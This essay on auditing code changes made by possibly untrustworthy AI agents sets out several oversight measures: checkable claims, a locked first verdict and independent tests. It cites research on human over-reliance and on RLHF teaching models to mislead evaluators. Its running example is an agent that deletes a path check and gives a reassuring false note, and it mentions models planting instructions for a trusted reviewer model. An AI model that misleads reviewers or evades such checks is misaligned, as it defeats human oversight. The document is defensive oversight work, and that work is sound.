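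A claim in the rewrite passes the test if a reviewer who goes to the stated place can tell whether it is true, and can do so faster than without the entry. The claim about callers passes. The comment "path already validated upstream" fails on its own, because "upstream" does not identify a specific place to check. A statement of the agent's purpose can stay even though nobody can verify it, because the reviewer needs it to understand the change. The reviewer may ask about any other claim marked "cannot be checked", but should not count it in favour of accepting the change.

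A claim can also be easier to refute than to confirm: one caller that passes on an unchecked name refutes claim 1, but finding one that validates properly proves very little. Even if a claim is false, the code may not have a defect. Fok and Weld point out that an AI can be right for the wrong reason. Here, the web server might strip `..` from every request before any caller sees it, in which case a reviewer who rejects the change because claim 1 is false would raise a false alarm.

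Fok and Weld add that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. Their argument does not cover auditing models. An auditor has reason to care, because a false reason is evidence about the model even when the code is sound. The team should therefore record every claim that reviewers find false, whatever the verdict on the change.

### Neutral wording may not protect the reviewer

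The experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* gives some reason to doubt that dropping words like "safe" is the main benefit of rewriting. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to judge from a short table of facts either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

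The four groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (*p* = .44), but they did differ in how often they followed the prediction (*p* = .03). Only the neutral explanation clearly raised this rate above that for the prediction alone. The mildly persuasive version came close, while the extremely persuasive one had a weaker effect, perhaps because people found its style unconvincing. Explanations seemed to raise agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with correct ones, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

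Removing persuasive language from a misleading explanation could therefore make it more believable. But the neutral explanations in this experiment would have failed Fok and Weld's test, because they gave reasons, such as a student's study time or absences, that cannot establish whether that particular student passed. A neutral sentence with a line number might do better, but Marusich and colleagues did not test one. They also studied only good-faith explanations, so their experiment doesn't show how neutral wording affects people when a model is trying to mislead them.

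### Keeping sources and contradictions

There is better evidence for pointing reviewers to places where they can check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, with answers from a fictional AI assistant that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the assistant.

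| What accompanied the answer | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers were shown alone, people agreed with wrong ones more than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points, but adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that drop. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which an audited model's own citations might not be.

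Of the 308 participants, 189 opened none of the links. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none, though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Reviewers could likewise skip looking up a line number. It is safer to print the whole function from each cited location under the claim, so that the trusted model does not choose which lines the reviewer sees.

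Kim and colleagues also found that some of the assistant's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one case, the assistant answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations were inconsistent, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

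A rewriter that aims for clear prose could easily remove this warning, for instance by leaving out one of the two population figures. Less obviously, it could alter the agent's note, which refers to "the caller" although the program has three. Changing this to "the callers validate the path" would look like a small grammatical correction, but it would hide a sign that the agent had looked at only one of them. Repairing a faulty argument also removes a warning, since people find an explanation less credible when its logic visibly fails. The trusted model should quote both sides of a contradiction and label it as a mismatch, as in the example above.

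A boilerplate description can also give reviewers a reason to look harder at a pull request, and a fluent rewrite would remove that reason. In the sample of mismatched pull requests that Gong and colleagues sorted by hand, 18.8% had placeholder or generic text for a description. Pull requests whose descriptions clearly conflicted with the code were accepted 28.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the rest. Some of the conflicting pull requests may have been unfinished, so the difference does not prove that reviewers noticed the conflict.

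### What a rewrite leaves out or adds

Attaching a code location to every claim works well for catching the most common mismatch that Gong and colleagues found, where the description includes changes that the code does not contain. The trusted model looks for the change, finds nothing and marks the claim. It can't catch omissions this way, because a change that the agent never mentioned produces no claim to check. Understated scope was the largest category among refactoring pull requests, which reorganise code without meaning to change what it does, and made up 40.5% of their mismatches. Simplifying `serve_file` is a refactoring task.

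To find omissions, the team can run the trusted model a second time and ask it to list everything that changed in the code. The reviewer's copy then includes any change that no claim covers. The second run must use the code alone, without the explanation, because language-model reviewers are themselves swayed by how a change is presented, as Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Agrees Too Much*.

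The rewriter may also shift the tone of what it reads. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) tested four models on summarising product reviews and news interviews, using another model to classify each text as positive, negative or neutral. On average, 21.86% of the summaries fell into a different class from the original. Most shifts were to or from neutral, and reversals between positive and negative were rare. Between 8.9% and 13.1% of each model's news interview summaries were neutral when the original was negative. In an audit, a rewrite could similarly make a worrying line in an agent's log read as routine.

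About 6% of the summaries were also clearly more similar to the beginning of the source than to the middle. Summarising the beginning, middle and end separately was one of the more successful remedies, and a team could do the same with a long log. The models were small or old, including GPT-3.5, and newer ones may do better.

A summary can add a slant without getting any fact wrong. One human-written summary of a BBC article reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model's version began with the country being "hit by a growing scandal". *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), which gives this example, measured slant in 15,499 summaries from 27 systems. It used three language models to label the summaries and expert labels on 320 of them to correct the estimates. Larger models, such as GPT-4 and versions of Claude,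 often had higher rates of slant than the human writers, even in health and science, where 31% of the human-written summaries were slanted.

All these summaries compressed a whole text, in the BBC case into a single sentence, which forces a choice of what to emphasise. Extracting claims one at a time should leave less room for that, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The comparison with originals therefore has to supply the number. The person doing it looks for claims that are missing, for wording stronger or weaker than the original, and for contradictions that have disappeared. If a fraction *d* of rewrites has such a fault, the chance that *n* randomly chosen comparisons reveal none is

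(1 − *d*)^*n*.

If *d* were as high as the 22% that Alessa and colleagues measured, 20 comparisons would have less than a 1% chance of missing every faulty rewrite. Ruling out a rate of 5% with similar confidence takes many more comparisons, since even 60 would have about a 5% chance of revealing no faults.

The position of the rewrite on the page probably matters too. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal et al., 2026), an experiment with 278 people, found that AI summaries of product reviews changed opinions more when people read them before the reviews than after. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had influenced them. Judging a product is very different from auditing code, but putting the list of claims below the changed code takes no extra effort.

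### Hidden instructions and shared errors

The trusted model has to read text written by the suspect model. The explanation or a code comment may include instructions meant for the trusted model, such as to treat a claim as confirmed. The team can limit the damage by giving the trusted model no tools and no part in the verdict, and by having it label any sentence that reads as an instruction so that a person sees the original. A script can check that the quoted words and line numbers exist. The trusted model may still follow the instructions, which is another reason to compare rewrites with originals.

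Even without manipulation, the two models may make the same mistake. If both wrongly treat joining a file name to a directory path as enough to keep a request inside that directory, the trusted model will not report a mismatch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they are individually accurate, or if they share a developer or architecture. A trusted model from another developer is therefore the better choice. A weaker one may share fewer of the audited model's errors, but it will make more of its own.

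A trusted model from a different developer can still share the original model's errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions and found that they shared some confident errors. The sample was small, and a few of the shared errors may have been mistakes in the answer key.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered multiple-choice questions wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, some model had the right answer. These were exam-style questions, and models' errors about code may overlap more or less. The results suggest that an objection is worth checking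 even if only one model raises it, and that agreement between models is weak evidence, so the trusted model should never write "confirmed" beside a claim.

### Reading a second model's findings

Many teams already have a second model review code before they merge it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) show how much information a team can lose by looking only at whether the reviewer passed the change. They had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a widely used web framework. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. The models could read the program and run tests, but did not see the agents' messages. The researchers labelled 55 of the changes wrong, although all 55 had passed the original tests.

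Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. The strongest model, Opus, accepted 67% at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. The nine combinations together accepted wrong changes 290 times. In 111 of those cases, the review described the defect that made the change wrong. Another 64 reviews described it in part, and 106 raised no concern.

The models rejected wrong changes in 205 of 495 reviews, or 41%. They also named 111 defects that they then let through. If a person had read the findings and acted on all of these, the figure would have been 64%. That is an upper limit for those cases, since a person would not recognise the importance of every finding. It also does not account for false alarms. Shen and colleagues did not sort the comments on sound changes that the models accepted, so it is unclear how many unfounded concerns a reviewer would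 have to read to find the real ones.

The study has other weaknesses. Language models did the sorting and no human checked their work. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of automatic review. More importantly, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the change got wrong, so a model that described the problem and still accepted the change may sometimes have been right.

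Whether a fault matters often depends on facts about the system that a person is more likely to know. The reviewer should therefore get the second model's findings without its verdict, with each finding linked to a line of code, as the rewritten claims are. If the model finds that `export.py` passes on a name a user typed, the reviewer needs to read that finding even if the model approved the change.

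## Recording a first verdict before reading the model's account

Even when a team hides the agent's account, the reviewer usually sees some of it eventually. Someone has to check the comments before the merge, and a reviewer who can't work out what a change was for will ask to see the note. A list of claims rewritten by a trusted model is still a version of the account. The team can let the reviewer read any of these after giving a verdict on the artefact. The reviewer can then compare the account with that verdict, and the team can see how the account changed it.

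### The steps

1. The reviewer works from the stripped copy and investigates as far as a verdict requires, for example by opening every file that calls the changed function.
2. They record a verdict (accept, reject or escalate), the grounds for it with line numbers, and the probability that the artefact has a defect.
3. They write down what evidence would change the verdict.
4. The review tool locks this entry and only then displays the model's account.
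5. The reviewer keeps or changes their own verdict. Any change, including a change in the probability, needs a reason that names something they have checked.
6. If the reviewer withdraws a rejection, a second person reviews the item from the stripped copy, without knowing the first person's verdict.

Suppose that in the file-serving example `export.py` does pass on a name that a user typed. The record might look like this:

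```
FIRST ENTRY, locked at 10:42
Verdict:       reject
Grounds:       serve_file no longer rejects outside paths;
               export.py, line 17, passes on a name that
               a user typed
Defect:        90% likely
Would change:  proof that something removes ".." from the
               name before it reaches line 17

SECOND ENTRY, 10:47, after reading the agent's note
Verdict:       reject (unchanged)
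Defect:        95% likely
Reason:        "the caller validates the path" is true of
               download.py (checked) but false of export.py
```

The line about what would change the verdict gives the reviewer a standard for judging the note. The agent's remark about the caller contains no proof about `..` and doesn't mention `export.py`, though it sounds like an answer to the objection. If the note had instead pointed to a web server setting that strips `..` from every request, the reviewer could have tested the setting and, if it worked, accepted the change. A reviewer whose first entry was only "looks risky, 60%" would have had no such standard, and the remark might have reassured them.

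### Precedents in forensic science and auditing

Forensic scientists proposed this order for DNA evidence. A sample from a crime scene may be degraded or contain DNA from several people, so the analyst must decide which genetic variants, or alleles, are really present. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may read the doubtful ones as matching it. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, recommended that the analyst first interpret the sample alone, estimate how many people contributed to it, and list the alleles that would include or exclude someone as a contributor. The analyst then sees the profiles of people whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and calculates how common a matching profile would be in the population. The analyst sees the suspect's profile last. A case manager who knows the rest of the file decides what to test and keeps irrelevant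 information from the analyst.

The list of alleles has the same purpose as the "would change" line, because it commits the analyst to a definition of a match before they know which definition would fit the suspect. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) developed the idea into linear sequential unmasking. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, this method also limits how far examiners may revise their first analysis after seeing the reference material and requires them to document any revision.

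*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the approach to expert decisions in general. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, the expanded method starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) gives laboratories a worksheet for applying it. For a code change, the same criteria would put the changed lines and a text search for callers first, a trusted model's findings next and the agent's own account last. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) argues that jurors should hear a recording before they read its transcript, because the transcript can shape what they hear. The same reasoning supports reading code before its comments.

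There was little evidence that the original procedure worked. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist who shared the concern about bias, replied to Krane and colleagues that nobody knew how common bias was among DNA analysts, so a laboratory that adopted the procedure would not know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues agreed that the question needed research, but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that analysts were immune. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, found that several of the studies they had cited tested students rather than practising examiners. A code review team can learn whether the procedure helps more easily than a crime laboratory can, because it can often find out later whether a change had a defect.

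More recent work supports the concern about bias, though not the remedy. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, each shown with a similarity score that was actually random. They judged candidates with higher scores to look more like the perpetrator. All the candidates were innocent, yet 74% of participants identified one as the perpetrator. A confident note from a model might similarly change how safe a line of code looks, and rereading the line afterwards may not undo that.

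Financial auditors work in a similar order when they check whether a company's figures are plausible. They use other data, such as the number of units shipped, to estimate what sales should have been, and they decide how large a difference would need explaining. They ask management about the difference only after that, and then look for evidence to support the answer. An auditor who asks first may adopt management's explanation as a starting point and look only for evidence that bears on it. Financial auditing is closer to auditing a model than the forensic case is, because the explanation comes from the party under review.

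### What happens to the first verdict

Experiments with AI advice suggest that people judge better before they see a wrong answer from the AI than after. It is less clear whether people stick to their better judgement once they see the wrong answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed data from 199 online workers who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others used one of three designs intended to make them think first. In one design, they decided alone, then saw the suggestion and could revise their answer. In another they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

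On meals where the AI was wrong, people without AI named the right ingredient in 49% of their answers. That figure was 8% when the suggestion appeared immediately and 27% for the three designs combined, so the designs recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. They also reduced agreement with the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, the designs made no clear difference to accuracy.

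This experiment is limited evidence for judging first, because the improvement it found was for the three designs combined. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs, so a half-minute delay may have worked as well as a first decision. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do better with the designs they liked less. A team that introduces a locked first verdict can therefore expect some complaints from reviewers, and those complaints won't mean that the method has failed.

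In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also assessed each case, and its assessment of the third contradicted the statements. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other judged it afterwards. Both groups also had to confirm or modify the assessment while it was on the screen. The table shows how many people were right in the third case, where the AI was wrong.

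| | Judged before seeing the AI | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI's assessment not on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or modifying the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Judging first greatly improved people's own judgements, but much of the advantage disappeared when they saw the AI's error. The remaining gap of nine points was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, produced the same pattern. Those who judged first gave more accurate ratings, but after seeing the AI's assessments, only 31.3% of them were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the other group. The medical students described earlier had also given a first assessment, and wrong advice with an explanation still swayed them.

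In the first experiment, many people seem to have become uncertain instead of adopting the AI's view. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 ended with the right answer and only 10 with the AI's wrong one, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". The closest equivalent in code review is to escalate. A reviewer who moves from rejecting a change to escalating it has lost some confidence but hasn't yet let the defect through.

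The response form may have contributed to the loss. Participants had already given their own judgement, but at the last step they had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, and they didn't have to explain why they had changed their minds. In the procedure above, the reviewer's own verdict stands unless they give a reason to change it. That could protect good first verdicts better, but Agudo and colleagues did not test it. They do describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first or not at all.

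### Investigating before the answer appears

The quality of a first verdict depends on the work behind it. In the main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 UK freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave a probability for each of two answers. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final judgement. Half of them also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its answer.

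The group with this guidance was right on 73% of the questions and the group without it on 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so about 16 hours of research per person produced no better results than copying its answers. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they saw it and again after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research had some value.

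Participants' comments help explain the second rise. When they found nothing against GPT-4's answer, many treated that as support for it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right. The guidance did little to prevent this. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of its suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

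Everyone in this experiment recorded a first probability, so the experiment can't show whether recording one helped. But participants recorded it before doing any research, on subjects most of them knew little about, and then investigated with GPT-4's answer already in mind. The procedure therefore puts the investigation before the first verdict. A reviewer who reads the agent's note before opening the three callers is likely to look for validation, find it in `download.py` and feel reassured. A reviewer who opens the callers first is guided only by the question of where each file name comes from.

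Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people did this by answering the questions they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer, rather than by questioning the model and finding its mistakes, as the result had seemed to show. In 399 attempts at factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.52) than those who answered incorrectly (5.60), and accuracy was highest when they sent none.

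Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more errors, so the pattern doesn't prove this explanation. It also didn't appear in a reading task where people had too little time to read the whole story. But if the explanation is right, the combined success is weak evidence of people's ability to check a model. Someone who defers whenever they don't know will miss all the errors they couldn't have found alone, and these make up a growing share as models improve. In the log, such a reviewer's first probabilities would be close to 50% on difficult items and then move to whatever the account supports.

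Reading the case against the model's answer may help somewhat. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, those who chatted with a model were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. Another group first read the model's arguments for both possible answers and was right 73% of the time. The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. A team could similarly ask a trusted model for the best argument that a change has a defect and show it to the reviewer alongside the agent's note.

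### Comments from other reviewers

The same question arises with comments from colleagues, which most code review tools display immediately. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders*, asked 85 developers to review one of two Java code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of them of the same kind. Half of the developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two similar bugs, and the researchers recorded who found the other two bugs in the change.

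In one change, the comment was about a function that would fail if it received null, Java's empty value. Developers rarely check for this because they expect the caller to have done so, and the agent's note encourages the same assumption about file paths. Of the developers who saw the comment, 62% found the second bug of this kind, compared with 12% of those who didn't see it. In the other change, the comment was about an error in the program's logic, a kind of bug that reviewers already look for, and seeing the comment made no clear difference.

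Spadini and colleagues expected the comments to distract developers from other kinds of bugs, but found no significant evidence of this. They concluded that the comments worked as useful reminders and saw no reason to hide them. The experiment was too small to rule out some distraction. Only 38 people reviewed the change with the null bugs, and 67% of those who saw the comment found the bug of a different kind, compared with 82% of those who didn't.

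Unlike an agent's note, these comments were true and reported a fault. A false assurance that the code is safe could have the opposite effect, but the experiment didn't test this. The results suggest that a reviewer should see specific findings from colleagues or a trusted model before giving a final verdict. If the reviewer sees them after locking the first entry but before reading the agent's account, the first look stays independent and the reviewer still gets the reminder.

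A colleague's verdict is different from a colleague's finding, particularly when the second person is supposed to check independently. Dror describes a 2024 Oregon court ruling that excluded testimony about one firearms examiner's verification of another's conclusions because the verifier already knew those conclusions. For the same reason, the second person in step 6 starts from the stripped copy and doesn't learn that a colleague rejected the change and then withdrew the rejection.

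### What the log of changes shows

Once the team knows which items had defects, it can compare the first verdicts with the final ones. Suppose the queue of 1,000 flagged items contains 50 defective ones, and reviewers initially reject 25 of the defective items and 250 of the sound ones. After reading the model's account, they withdraw 5 of the 25 correct rejections and 150 of the 250 incorrect ones.

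| | First verdict | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items rejected, out of 50 | 25 | 20 |
| Sound items rejected, out of 950 | 250 | 100 |

Reviewers withdrew one in five of their correct rejections, which lowered the catch rate from 50% to 40%. This loss is easy to miss in the overall figure, because 150 of the 155 withdrawals (97%) were justified. The share of correct rejections that reviewers withdraw is therefore a more useful measure, and the team should report it separately from the share of false alarms they withdraw.

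The team can also use these numbers to decide whether to show the account at all. In this example, showing it removes 150 false alarms and adds five misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 30 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the account also leads reviewers to reject defective items they had first accepted, the team should subtract those catches from the five extra misses.

Reviewers may change some verdicts because they looked at the code again, not because they read the account. To estimate how many, the team can ask reviewers to reconsider a random sample of items before seeing the account. If reviewers withdraw 4% of their correct rejections in this sample and 20% on other items after reading the account, the account probably explains most of the difference.

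The log is less informative if reviewers treat the first entry as a formality. Judging first takes extra minutes, and a reviewer with a long queue can type "looks risky, 50%" and go straight to the model's account. Entries without line numbers, or made within seconds of opening the item, are warning signs. The team should also not treat every changed verdict as a mistake, because reviewers may then defend a false alarm even after the account has led them to good evidence that the code is sound.

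## Writing tests independently of the model

In the file-serving example, the reviewer reached a first verdict by reading the code. Running it can give stronger evidence. A test runs code on some input and compares the result with an expected one. The agent wrote three tests and all three passed, but it chose both the inputs and the expected results, so its tests are framing, just as its note is. All three request files with ordinary names, which the function returns correctly with or without the deleted check.

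The inputs and expected results of an independent test come from the specification, not from the audited model or its code. Writing such a test takes longer than reading the model's own tests, so a busy reviewer will be tempted to read the model's tests carefully instead.

### Why reading the model's tests is not enough

Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment rejected only about half of the incorrect assertions they read. The most misleading assertion was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1], but the assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it. Someone who had first written down the right result for a list with a repeated element would have found the mistake easily.

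Some assertions came with a comment describing what they checked, but overall these comments made no significant difference to programmers' accuracy. Programmers who saw a comment that left out part of what the assertion checked were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who saw no comment. That gap may be due to chance, but programmers were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones. They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5).

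Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that broke it, usually to confirm a suspicion. They relied on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong. Experience with Python or with writing assertions did not predict accuracy in the main experiment. The study didn't compare reading a test with writing one, but writing a test forces the reviewer to work out an example, which many of these programmers did only once they were suspicious.

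### Tests that repeat the fault

A model's test can also be wrong in the same way as the code. If a model reads the file-serving function after the check has been removed, it may write a test that requests `../notes.txt` and checks that the file is returned. The test will pass, and the leak will look like intended behavior.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 pull requests from the Python projects SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They inserted small faults that the projects' own tests missed, then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write tests for the changed code, showing it only the faulty version. They ran each test on both the faulty and the correct versions.

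| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforce the fault (first row) were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as tests that reveal it (second row). The imbalance would be worse in practice, because test-generating tools usually keep only tests that pass on the code they are given, so they would discard every test in the second row. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them.

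Many of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error. In one SciPy example, the inserted fault made an ordinary function call fail, and the generated test asserted that it should fail. Between 83% and 91% of tests like this still enforced their fault at the end of the project history that the researchers followed. A developer who fixes such a fault sees a test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

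The researchers selected artificial faults that existing tests missed, so the percentages do not apply directly to an agent's own mistakes. Charoosaei and colleagues describe an earlier study that found a similar problem on short functions, where tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%.

### The steps

1. The reviewer collects the request, the documentation and any other statement of what the code should do, and writes each requirement as a sentence that is either true or false of the program. If the specification leaves something open, they ask the requester.
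2. Before reading the changed code, they write inputs and the exact result that each should produce. They may need to look up a function's name and what kind of input it takes, but not how it works.
3. They add boundary cases, meaning inputs just on either side of a limit in the specification.
4. They add a general property that must hold for every input, and have a program check it on many generated inputs.
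5. If a reference implementation exists (another version that people have reason to trust), they run both versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference.
6. They check the tests themselves by running them on deliberately altered copies of the code.
7. They run the tests on the submitted code, read the code, and add tests for anything unexpected before recording the first verdict.

Suppose the documentation for the file-serving program says that it publishes the files in `/srv/public` and nothing else. The reviewer can write these tests without having seen the function:

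| Request | Expected result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| `report.pdf` | File returned | Ordinary use |
| `docs/../report.pdf` | File returned | Contains `..` but stays inside |
| `../../config` | Refused | Leads outside |
| `../public-old/a.txt` | Refused | A neighbouring directory with a similar name |
| `/etc/hosts` | Refused | A full path instead of a relative one |
| `link.txt` | Refused | A link inside the directory to a file outside it |

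The reviewer needs to confirm the last row with the developer, because somebody may have put such a link there on purpose, and a test based on a guess may not check the intended behavior.

The reviewer should send these requests through the whole program, once for each of the three files that call `serve_file`. Calling the function directly would show that it no longer refuses `../../config`, but the change is still safe if every caller refuses it first. Here, `download.py` and `preview.py` refuse the request, but `export.py` returns the file. This shows that the note's claim that "the caller validates the path" is false for `export.py`, so the reviewer doesn't have to judge how plausible the note sounds.

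To test the general property, the reviewer can put a file containing a unique string just outside the published directory. The response must never contain that string, whatever name a user requests, so the reviewer doesn't have to work out a separate expected result for each generated name.

The old function can also serve as a reference implementation for this change, since the developer asked for simpler code without different behaviour. The new function should give the same results as the old one, so any difference that reaches a user needs an explanation. A new feature has no old version to compare with, and an old version may have faults that a comparison would treat as correct.

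### Testing the tests

Passing tests are weak evidence that code works if they would also have passed on broken code. Mutation testing checks for this. A program makes many copies of the code, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The altered copies are called mutants, and a mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails on it. The share of mutants killed indicates how thorough the tests are.

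The old version of `serve_file` is a good starting point because it still contains the check. The table shows which tests detect each of five alterations when the tests call the altered function directly.

| Alteration to the old function | Agent's three tests | Reviewer's tests that detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the check, so that it refuses permitted files and returns forbidden ones | Detected | All six |
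| Delete the check | Missed | All four that expect a refusal |
| Compare only the start of the directory's name | Missed | `../public-old/a.txt` |
| Stop working out where the path leads | Missed | `../../config`, `../public-old/a.txt`, `link.txt` |
| Resolve `..` but not links | Missed | `link.txt` |

The agent's tests detect only one of the five alterations, and they miss the deletion that the agent actually made. The reviewer's tests detect all five, but they would have missed two without the neighbouring directory and the link. An undetected alteration shows the reviewer which test to add next.

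Standard mutation tools may not produce all of these. Charoosaei and colleagues used alterations that replaced arithmetic operators, comparisons, logical connectors such as "and", constants, or returned values, but none that deleted a whole check. A reviewer worried about missing safeguards should therefore delete some existing checks by hand and see whether any test fails.

Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original. On Linux, for example, replacing `os.sep` with `"/"` changes nothing. No general method can identify every such mutant, so a score below 100% doesn't always mean a test is missing. Charoosaei and colleagues gave a language model up to eight attempts to write a test that distinguished each surviving mutant from the original. It succeeded for about 41% of the survivors in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% in pandas. The rest were either equivalent to the original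 or hard to detect.

A project's existing tests may be weak too. They killed 58.6% of the mutants in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and only 16.0% in pandas. These figures probably understate the tests' overall quality, because the researchers chose pull requests with lines that the tests did not cover. But changes often include untested lines. All 55 of the wrong Django changes that Shen and colleagues studied had passed the original tests, so passing all existing tests is not much of a reason to accept an agent's work.

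A reviewer's impression of a test is a poor substitute for measuring how many faults it catches. Kaufman and Murali asked programmers to rate how completely each assertion captured what a function should do. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of faulty versions of the function that the assertion could detect.

### When reviewers' tests are easy to predict

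Independence did not fully protect the reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers compared how well people judged a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of.

In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for the answer. In the other, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a competition-style problem, and they could write and run their own tests.

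Collecting enough human judgements to train on is expensive, so Wen and colleagues used stand-ins for human approval. For questions, a second model scored each answer and argument. One version of this model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on their general preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, the researchers found that human evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward agreed with the evaluators' ratings (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (0.63).

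The table shows how often people accepted outputs that were wrong. The catch rate is 100% minus these figures.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific scoring | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general scoring | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

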